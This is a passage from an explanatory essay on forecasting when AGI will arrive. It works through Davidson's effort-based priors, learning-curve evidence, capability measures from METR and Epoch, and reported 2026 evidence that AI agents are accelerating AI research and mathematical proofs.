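| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

On average, experience and time each account for about half of the decline in costs. If this held elsewhere, tripling the growth of cumulative production would make costs fall about twice as fast. Wright's law predicts that they would fall three times as fast, while Moore's law predicts no change in speed.

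The even split is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war, and other assumptions about this can raise the share credited to time to about 70%. The contract-price result is the weakest, partly because it leaves out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods and whose prices rose. The effect of experience also disappears if each of the remaining services has its own time trend, although the estimate is very imprecise with so few series. Products also differed greatly in how much they gained from experience.

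"Time" is a misleading name for the other half, because it covers everything that lowered costs but didn't depend on how many units of that product a factory had made, including knowledge from other industries. It probably also covers some research, since Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research data for each product and federal research was growing very fast. In the labor data, the time effect alone would have cut the hours per unit by about 23% a year, which is hard to imagine without the wartime mobilization. Much of what they credit to time may therefore be the result of effort elsewhere.

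Likewise, an AGI forecaster who counts only AI companies' spending will miss any contribution from other fields, and may credit the resulting progress to the passage of time.

### From cheaper products to a first success

The cost studies cover only technologies that already existed. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten years of production data, so their 62 technologies can't show how long it takes to invent something or how often people try and fail. Davidson's list is also biased towards successes, but less strongly.

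*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) states that learning curves are valid only for technologies that companies already sell, and that costs may rise at first. It also distinguishes learning from production, which depends on how much a company makes, from learning through research, which depends on the research budget. A manufacturer that has built 1,000 bombers is looking for cheaper ways to build a working design, but AI developers don't yet have a working AGI.

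The cost studies are more relevant to the condition that AGI must cost no more than a human. If developers build a system that can do the tasks but costs too much to run, they will face a problem much like those in the studies, and fast-growing production should help to lower the cost.

The studies may also apply to the ability to do the tasks, depending on how AGI arrives. If AI systems improve gradually until they can do everything people can, AGI is a threshold on a curve like the one for chips, and faster-growing effort should bring it sooner. If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made, the record of drug approvals is the better guide, but it describes the average of hundreds of successes. The number of approvals can hold steady each year while some diseases get a drug within a decade and others never get one.

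## How is a rate per year converted into a rate per unit of effort?

To convert a rate per year into a rate per unit of effort, a forecaster has to estimate how fast effort was growing in the older programs. If AI research grows as fast as a typical research field, Davidson does not change the calendar forecast. If it grows faster, he counts each year of AI research as several ordinary years. This raises his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% when he measures effort in researchers, and to 15% when he measures it in computation. Growth rates closer to those of the past few years can raise the estimate much further, but only if the fast-growing input contributes as much as researchers do.

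### Counting one year as several

Davidson first sets the expected growth rate at 4.3% a year, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the growth of American research since the 1930s. AI research would have grown at this rate if it had kept a constant share of American research.

Ideally, he writes, the rate would come from the same research efforts he used to set the first-trial probability. A national average may also not represent a typical field, because the biggest fields dominate it. A few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could produce the same 4.3% average. He therefore repeats the calculation with 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields.

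Next he estimates how fast AI research has grown, but his sources give very different rates. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. AI publications in OECD data grew 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but only 3% a year in the last decade. A 2017 Tencent study estimated that there were 200,000 AI researchers, which implies growth of about 17% a year if there were ten in 1956. He uses 11%, which comes from a count of peer-reviewed papers.

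The 4.3% growth rate includes spending on equipment, while the growth rate based on paper counts doesn't. So much AI research spending goes to chips that paper counts probably understate the field's growth by comparison.

The last step is to count trials, which Davidson defines as 1% increases in the total researcher-years so far. A field growing at 4.3% a year completes about 4.2 trials a year, and one growing at 11% completes about 10.5. He sets the chance per trial so that the forecast for a field growing at 4.3% exactly matches the calendar forecast.

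The arithmetic is easier to follow in *standard years*, where one standard year is the proportional growth that a typical field achieves in a year. If cumulative effort grows at a rate *g*, each calendar year contains

ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.043)

standard years. At 11% growth, that is about 2.5. A doubling of cumulative effort is worth about 16.5 standard years, however long it takes.

The forecast then needs only one formula, which generalizes the calendar calculation. With a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and *n* failures so far, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

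*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The calendar forecast of 4.2% comes from *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16. At 11% growth, the 64 years become 159 standard years and the 16 years become 40. The chance is then 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. If the typical field grew at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, AI's growth would be less unusual and the chance would be 5.1%.

### Why percentages and not amounts?

Davidson counts each 1% increase in cumulative research as a trial because he relies on essentially the same model as Bloom and colleagues, in which each such increase improves a technology by the same percentage. He then assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in research does too. If he had counted each researcher-year as a trial instead, a field with ten times as many researchers would get ten times as many trials.

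He acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute. Someone could hold instead that equal absolute improvements in the technology are equally likely to produce AGI. Each successive 1% improvement would then be more likely to produce AGI than the last, because it would be a larger absolute step. He finds this unappealing because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more common with each 1% of progress.

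Counting amounts of effort also produces forecasts that are far too precise. With researcher-years as trials, half the probability lies between a third of the median effort and three times that amount. A field growing at 11% a year crosses that range in about 21 years, and a field that triples its effort every year crosses it in two years.

The result would also depend almost entirely on the median. At 11% growth, total researcher-years rise 5.3-fold between 2020 and 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 4% if the median were 100 times the 2020 total, and 68% if it were equal to the 2020 total.

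A forecaster who counts each researcher-year as a trial would learn very little from failure. After 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, they would be as optimistic about the following year as ever, because each year would still bring a large share of all the trials to date. Davidson considers this unreasonable. He also tried a compromise in which each extra researcher in a given year adds less than the one before, but these diminishing returns reset every year. The results looked plausible, but he thought the theory behind the compromise was weaker.

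### Why faster growth helps less than it seems

The table shows Davidson's results for different growth rates, with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Growth in total AI researcher-years | Standard years per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| 4.3% | 1.0 | 4.2% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% |

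At 21% growth, each year contains 4.5 times as many trials as in a typical field, but the chance of AGI is only 2.6 times as high. The calculation assumes that AI research has grown at 21% since 1956, so faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials. If researchers have put in much more effort than expected without success, the problem is probably harder than expected.

This caps the forecast at 20%. As the growth rate rises, the 300 in the formula matters less, and the chance approaches 16/(64 + 16). Laplace's rule gave the same figure because it too allows for hardly any difficulty beyond what the failures have shown.

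The ceiling applies only if growth was always fast. If growth has sped up, there are more future trials without more past failures. If total researcher-years had grown at 4.3% until 2020 and then at 11%, the chance by 2036 would be 40/(300 + 64 + 40 − 1), or 9.9%, compared with 8% for a field that had always grown at 11%. Davidson is right that slower past growth makes little difference when the change is this modest, but AI's inputs have sped up far more.

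### Converting computation

Computation is harder to convert because there is no record of how fast training compute grows in a typical research field. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system and sets the chance per trial in several ways.

One way is to estimate an exchange rate between computation and researchers. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years, growing at 11% a year, doubled about once in that time. So one doubling of research seemed to be worth about 5.5 doublings of computation, and he uses five.

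He starts counting from the computation that $1 would have bought in 1956. By 2020, computation had become 100 billion times cheaper, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3. Together these amount to about 59 doublings of computation, which count as 12 doublings of research, or 193 standard years.

For 2036, he uses the two scenarios from his log-uniform forecast, a cautious one with a $100 million training run and an aggressive one with a $100 billion run. A table heading in his report misprints the aggressive figure as $100 million. The cautious case adds 11 doublings of computation, or 37 standard years, so the chance of AGI is 37/(300 + 193 + 37 − 1), or 7%. The aggressive case adds 21 doublings, which raises the chance to about 12%.

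Two of his other methods use biology. The lifetime anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ calculations, his estimate of what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. His version of the evolutionary anchor reaches 50% at 10⁴¹ calculations. Like the log-uniform prior, which he also includes, the evolutionary anchor starts counting only at 10²¹ calculations.

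| Basis for the chance per trial | Counting starts | Largest run costs $100 million | Largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with researchers | 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | at 10²¹ calculations | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform prior | at 10²¹ calculations | 15% | 29% |
| Equal weight on all four | | 11% | 20% |

The evolutionary anchor gives a higher chance than the lifetime anchor, even though it assumes that AGI needs far more computation, because fewer failures count against it. Someone who believed in the lifetime anchor would have expected AGI to be about as likely as not by 2020, so its absence should lower their estimate considerably. There would have been very few failures for someone who started counting at 10²¹ calculations, because GPT-3 used only about 300 times that many.

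Davidson's 15% is roughly the average of the bottom row. The methods that start in 1956 average about 11%, and those that start later average about 20%. A good part of the rise above his researcher-based 8% therefore comes from the late start rather than the growth of computation.

To reach his overall estimate, he gives 30% of the initial weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions in which AGI by 2020 was most probable. The result is again about 8%.

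### An updated forecast for 2027 to 2036

Davidson also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. But this calculation uses the growth rates he chose in 2021, and AI's inputs have grown much faster since then.

The following update illustrates his method with newer growth rates. It keeps his first-trial probability of 1/300 and his 11% growth rate up to 2020, and assumes no AGI by the end of 2026.

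Counting years alone still gives 2.6%.

Suppose that effort has grown 30% a year since 2020 and continues to do so. This is a plausible guess for growth in the number of researchers during a hiring boom. Each year then contains ln(1.3)/ln(1.043), or 6.2, standard years. There were 159 failures up to 2020 and 37 since, for a total of 196. The next ten years add 62 trials, so the chance of success in that period is 62/(300 + 196 + 62 − 1), or 11%.

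If effort has instead tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on compute has done recently, each year counts as 26 standard years. There are then 159 + 157 = 316 failures, and the next ten years add 261 trials. The chance is 261/(300 + 316 + 261 − 1), or 30%.

| Yearly growth in effort | Standard years to 2020 | 2021 to 2026 | 2027 to 2036 | Chance of AGI, 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% throughout (same as counting years) | 64 | 6 | 10 | 2.6% |
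| 11% throughout | 159 | 15 | 25 | 5% |
| 11% to 2020, then 30% | 159 | 37 | 62 | 11% |
| 11% to 2020, then 70% | 159 | 76 | 126 | 19% |
| 11% to 2020, then tripling | 159 | 157 | 261 | 30% |
| 30% throughout | 399 | 37 | 62 | 8% |
| Tripling throughout | 1,670 | 157 | 261 | 11% |

The last row shows how much the speed-up matters. A field that had tripled its effort every year since 1956 would have the same ten years ahead of it as one that began tripling in 2021, but about a third of the chance of success, because it would already have gone through nearly six times as many trials without producing AGI.

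The calculation assumes that cumulative effort speeds up as soon as yearly effort does, but in practice its growth rate takes a few years to catch up. Allowing for this delay lowers the result for 30% growth from 11.2% to 10.6%, because cumulative effort is still catching up after 2026. It raises the result for tripling from 30% to 31%, because the delay reduces the number of failures counted between 2021 and 2026 and hardly affects later years.

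The 30% figure is best read as a high estimate because it applies the growth of one leading company's compute spending to the whole field and assumes that this growth continues until 2036, although it may well slow after 2028. The 70% row matches the growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending since 2023, much of which isn't research. The 11% figure requires neither of the 30% figure's assumptions, but it depends on a guess about hiring.

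### Were the spending assumptions right?

In his March 2021 report, Davidson called $100 million a conservative figure for the cost of the largest training run in 2036, because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He thought $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investment had produced promising and profitable systems. He used $1 billion for his overall estimate.

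Developers covered 97% of the cautious scenario's growth in computation, measured in orders of magnitude, in about five years instead of 16. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The scenario ends with a $100 million run at prices 100 times lower, which would take about 6.5 × 10²⁶. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

No developer has published the cost of the largest training runs, so it can only be estimated roughly. Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much computation as GPT-3, and at GPT-3's price per calculation that would have cost $7.7 billion. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so five years later the same computation would cost about $2 billion. This estimate could easily be too high, because developers may also have learned to use their chips more efficiently. If they got five times as much computation out of each chip, the run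 cost about $400 million, which is still four times the cautious figure for 2036.

The aggressive assumption is still far off but no longer looks extravagant. To reach $100 billion in 2036, the cost of the largest run would have to grow by about 43% a year from $2 billion, or 65% a year from $400 million. Spending on compute at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing several times faster. But Anthropic spent a total of $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $100 billion run would equal two and a half years of spending at that rate.

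The extra doublings from faster-than-expected growth have already happened without producing AGI, so faster growth doesn't necessarily raise the compute forecast. With the exchange rate of five and Grok 4's training run as the latest point, AI has been through about 228 standard years. Reaching the aggressive scenario's level of computation by 2036 would add only 34 more, and the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 would be 6%. If training compute instead kept growing fivefold a year throughout the decade, the chance would be 13%.

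### The inputs that remain judgment calls

The conversion uses data instead of a guess for how fast effort grows, but it keeps Davidson's other guesses. The most important is still the first-trial probability, though it matters less when effort grows faster, as the illustrative figures for 2027 to 2036 show.

| Growth in effort since 2020 | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
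| Counting years only | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 30% a year | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Tripling every year | 39% | 30% | 17% |

If forecasters count years, one who starts with a chance of 1/100 ends up with six times the chance of one who starts with 1/1000. If they count effort instead, and effort triples every year, the ratio is only 2.3. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take 1,000 ordinary years could still give it a one-in-six chance in the next ten years.

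The first-trial probability is an input that is easy to confuse with the result. Epoch AI gives Davidson's best guess for it as 4%, but that figure is his calendar-based probability of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have implied a 50% chance of AGI by 1980.

#### The exchange rate

The weight given to computation relative to research matters almost as much. If a doubling of computation counted as much as a doubling of research, Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 13% in the cautious case and 22% in the aggressive one. If it counted a tenth as much, they would be 4.4% and 8.1%.

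His evidence for a rate of about five is thin, because it comes from one test of image recognition over seven years and depends on his estimate of how fast the number of researchers grew. If total researcher-years had grown at 21% a year, they would have nearly doubled twice in that time, and the exchange rate would be about three. He also points out that a doubling of research may be worth more than 5.5 doublings of computation, because researchers invent new kinds of AI system as well as making existing methods more efficient.

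This problem especially affects the 30% in the illustration, because that figure treats a doubling of spending on compute as equal to a doubling of research. At an exchange rate of five, tripling computation every year counts as only 5.2 standard years per year instead of 26, and the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 falls from 30% to about 10%, slightly below the result for 30% growth in researchers. Most of the gap between a moderate forecast and a very high one therefore depends on how much computation can advance research without more people.

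#### The start date and the weight of failure

The start date hardly affects a calendar forecast, but it matters more when trials come quickly, because a later start then removes many more failures. The main alternative to 1956 is 2000, roughly when, by Davidson's estimate, $1 billion could first buy machines as powerful as a human brain. Starting in 2000 raises his central researcher-based estimate from 8% to 10% and his high one from 15% to 25%.

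People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so the count of trials could start in 5000 BC. If each year is weighted by its technological progress, this adds only 139 trials before 1956, because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. The calendar forecast of AGI by 2036 then falls from 4.2% to 3.1%. Weighting all the years equally would nearly rule out AGI by that date.

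A forecaster must also decide how much weight to give each failure. Davidson usually adds one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does. If he adds only half a success, each failure counts twice as much in the formula, and the yearly chance falls faster. The change lowers the calendar forecast from 4.2% to 3.6% and the researcher-based forecast from 7.9% to 5.8%. In the illustration with tripling effort, it would lower the chance from 30% to 20%. He prefers one success mainly because the resulting updates seem more reasonable to him.

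### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Critics of the method object that AI research had no identifiable first trial. Nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 made an attempt at AGI that might have succeeded, and early work on an invention usually has no chance of complete success. If the critics are right, it makes little sense to assign a probability to the first trial, let alone to base a forecast for 2036 on it.

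Davidson grants that the early probabilities are unrealistic, but replies that the first-trial probability is a way of stating how long AGI would probably take. A forecaster can choose it by asking how likely success is within 50 or 100 years, without picturing any single attempt. The forecast then stays the same whatever the length of a trial, because shorter trials each get a lower chance of success. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99% if a trial lasts a month instead of a year.

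He also tested models in which success is impossible or very unlikely at the start. In one, AGI requires several independent achievements, each of unknown difficulty. The chance of completing them all is tiny in the first few years, then rises for some decades before slowly falling. Holding the chance of AGI within 100 years at 25%, he found that requiring two achievements raises the calendar forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%. The forecasts rise because the model moves some of the probability from the early years to the decades after 2020. In another model, researchers must complete ten steps in order, and the yearly chance of success is within a factor of two of the original after about 50 years.

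This is a good answer to the complaint about 1956, but a less convincing defense of the forecast for the next ten years, because these models assume that nobody knows how many steps are left and that there may be only one. Someone who believes that several independent problems are still unsolved should give a much lower figure. In an example that applies Laplace's rule to each problem separately, Davidson finds that the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% with one problem left to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Evidence that AI systems are already close to AGI would raise the figure. Davidson deliberately leaves out both kinds of evidence so that people who disagree about the state of AI can use the result as a starting point.

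## Is the input that is growing the one that limits progress?

AI research is probably limited by more than computation. Progress sped up in 2024, when developers adopted a new way of training models, although training compute was growing no faster. It seems to have sped up again at one company in 2026, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. A forecaster who counts only computation could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

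### If AGI needs new ideas

Shulman argued that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year has become much higher because developers are scaling up computation faster than they used to. His critics reply that this follows only if developers are scaling up every input AGI needs. If AGI also needs new ideas about intelligence as important as probability theory or the universal computer, developers could increase computation by many orders of magnitude without getting closer to those ideas.

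Few people have deep ideas, and hiring more researchers doesn't add many who do. New AI researchers have mostly read the same papers, and many of them scale up, apply or vary existing methods, so ten new researchers don't explore ten new directions. Deep ideas also tend to come in sequence, so adding people doesn't let anyone start on the third idea before someone has had the second.

Developers with enough computation could try to get round this by rerunning evolution, but someone would first have to design an artificial world in which intelligence can evolve. A crude design would probably produce nothing interesting. A more realistic world would need more computation, and shortcuts to reduce that computation might remove whatever made evolution work. Evolution also took a very long chain of generations, each of which could begin only after the one before.

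The best reply is that machine learning advances largely by experiment. Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, and more computation lets them test more ideas at larger scales. Some ideas work well only at large scale. Researchers had known since the 1980s how to train neural networks by backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back to the connections that caused them. But these networks didn't beat other methods at image recognition until 2012, after graphics chips had made large networks affordable. An idea needed for AGI may likewise already be in print but require more computation to work.

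But experiments can only test ideas that someone has thought of. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation beat systems built on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers still have to invent those general methods, although people often cite the essay as a reason to think that only computation matters.

How much the objection lowers a forecast depends on how likely it is that an idea is missing. If effort triples every year, Davidson's method gives a 30% chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036, while counting years gives 2.6%. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 30% if no idea is missing, and the 2.6% if one is, because ideas would still arrive at the old pace. The combined chance is then about 16% if the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an idea is missing, and about 5% if the forecaster thinks there is a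 90% chance.

### Why ten times the staff is not ten times the speed

In the 1960s and 1970s, the economists F. M. Scherer and Edwin Mansfield studied how much faster a company can finish a development project by spending more on it. They described a trade-off in which each further cut in a project's duration costs more than the last. Scherer gave several reasons for this. A company in a hurry starts later steps before it has the results of earlier ones, so it has to redo some of the work. It also tries several designs at once because it can't wait to learn which is best, and it assigns more people to each task than can usefully share it.

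Suppose 100 researchers would finish a project in ten years. Four of those years go to steps that nobody can hurry, such as waiting for one result before planning the next experiment. The other six go to tasks that more people can share. But researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so suppose also that their useful output rises only with the square root of their number.

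| Researchers | Years to finish | Speed compared with 100 researchers | Researcher-years used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1× | 1,000 |
| 1,000, with no duplication | 4.6 | 2.2× | 4,600 |
| 1,000, with duplication | 5.9 | 1.7× | 5,900 |
| 10,000, with duplication | 4.6 | 2.2× | 46,000 |
| No limit | 4 | 2.5× | no limit |

A staff of 1,000 would take almost six years to finish the project, though a forecaster who knew that it needed 1,000 researcher-years would expect them to finish in one.

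Duplication alone weakens Davidson's conversion less than this suggests. He compares growth in AI research with growth in a typical field, where researchers also duplicate each other's work. If useful work rises with the square root of staff in both, the square roots cancel, and a field growing at 30% a year still makes 6.2 ordinary years of progress in one year. Duplication lowers the forecast only if it is worse in AI, which is plausible for a field that hires so quickly.

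Steps that nobody can speed up are a bigger problem, because they take as long in a fast-growing field as in a slow one. If these steps make up much of the path to AGI, years are partly the right unit after all.

AI agents could change this because they can work faster than people as well as in larger numbers. Adding researchers doesn't shorten the four years in the example. If most of that time is spent thinking, and agents think ten times as fast, the four years shrink to about five months. But faster thinking hardly helps if most of the time is spent waiting for models to train.

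### Has faster growth in inputs brought faster progress?

Two measures of AI capability go back far enough to compare with the growth of inputs. One comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026, AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), about the same as Greenblatt's figure for 2025.

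The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5, the highest score up to then.

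| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | doubled every 210 days | doubled every 4 to 4.5 months in early 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year without reasoning | 14 points a year with reasoning |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | no clear change |

Progress sped up by both measures while training compute kept growing at about the same rate, so faster growth in training compute is unlikely to be the cause. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored 137.6 without reasoning training, only slightly more than the 136.6 that the much smaller o1-mini had scored with such training five months earlier.

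The critics can cite this as support, because a new method did what more computation of the old kind had not. But the method came from experiments at a company with a lot of computing power. Developers could also scale up reinforcement learning quickly, since they had spent little on it before. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from growth in an input that the usual compute figures measure poorly.

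Meta's open models show roughly how much more computation improves a model when little else changes. Meta trained the Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times the computation. It scores 15 points higher on Epoch's index. The Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters took about 50 times the computation of the one with 8 billion and scores 14 points higher, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. At these rates, fivefold annual growth in training computation would add 6 to 11 points a year. That could explain a large part of the gain of 14 points a year, but probably not all of it.

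Greenblatt's experience suggests that adding computation can also produce less progress than expected. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning and completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Developers did both, but he saw no very large jumps and judged progress to be around 50% faster than its historical rate.

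#### How far to trust the measures

The acceleration itself seems more certain than its size. Epoch AI analyzed the best scores from all kinds of model and found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. An increase from 6 points a year to 14 would be a 130% speedup, but this compares two kinds of model instead of tracking the best one over time.

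The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming and other tasks with easily checked answers, where reinforcement learning improves performance most. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have seen the same speed-up. If AGI still lacks deep conceptual work, neither measure is a good test of progress toward it.

Neither measure shows how far away AGI is. Points on Epoch's index, like IQ points, are not necessarily equal, so a gain from 150 to 160 may be larger or smaller than a gain from 110 to 120. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's time horizon to estimate how much computation it would take to build an AI that could replace a company's programmers, but they came to think the method had huge weaknesses (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or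 whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster and faster as computation increases, and their answers lead to vastly different forecasts.

### Google and Anthropic in late 2026

If AI can do AI research, developers can turn computation into research labor, and the supply of researchers may no longer limit progress. Two leading companies provided conflicting evidence on this in the autumn of 2026.

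Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, and that people remained involved even though AI had automated some components. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

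It isn't surprising that so much AI-written code had so little effect on the overall pace. If programming takes a fifth of the time in a research project, doing it instantly makes the project only 25% faster, and the other steps then limit its speed.

Inputs may still be important even though the index has risen steadily. If each doubling of an input brings an equal gain, an input that grows at a constant percentage rate should make the index rise in a straight line. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organizational investment, as an effort-based forecaster would expect.

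A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become important to the work without yet raising its overall pace, or the pace may have changed since October. The company's measurements are better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remark in an interview.

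#### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

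METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, a shortage of research labor was one of the things holding Anthropic back, and AI has begun to supply that labor.

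The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

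In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up to AI on a logarithmic scale is one way to get this figure, since 1.9^0.8 is about 1.7. The same calculation turns METR's 1.4 into 1.3. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would put AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4.

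Lifland and colleagues point out that making progress 1.7 times as fast requires making each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computation for experiments. For example, if the pace rises with the square root of labor and the square root of that computation, labor has to rise 2.9-fold to produce that speedup while computation stays the same.

The result led the forecasters to shorten their timelines sharply. They now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even 35% is higher than the 30% that Davidson's method gives for the whole decade to 2036 when effort triples every year.

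Those forecasts depend heavily on one company and on a guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the model behind them had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. An error that large is a good reason to change the forecast, but also a reason to doubt the model. Google's finding matters too, because if AI automatically sped up research once it wrote most of the code, Google should have seen a significant effect by October.

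### What large teams of agents have achieved

The strongest evidence that computation can now produce intellectual work comes from mathematics. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. More famous results followed. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

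That comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for one person. The agents finished in less than four days, so this problem had few steps that could not be sped up. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a similar case, in which dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

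Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because the problem is already stated, a computer can check each step of a proof, and agents can explore thousands of approaches without waiting for results from the outside world. Ideas in AI research are slower to test. A new training method may look good in a small model and fail in a large one, and testing it in the large one takes chips and time.

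The proofs also don't settle whether agents can supply the deep ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." People may still have supplied some of the direction, but the proofs are not routine calculations. Anyone who thinks AI can't contribute to conceptual work now has to explain how it helped solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

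### Is investment a cause of progress or a sign of it?

Investment and progress can rise together even if investment does little to cause progress. Investors put more into AI when they see models improve, so spending would surge even after a breakthrough that it did not cause. A forecaster who assumed that investment caused all of the progress that accompanied it would overestimate how much progress more spending will produce.

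How much a surge in investment shows about progress depends on its cause. Fusion budgets rose in the 1970s because of an energy crisis, so the increase showed little about how close a reactor was. Today's investment in AI follows visible improvement and rapidly growing revenue, which makes it better evidence that the technology works, although it also reflects what investors hope AI will become.

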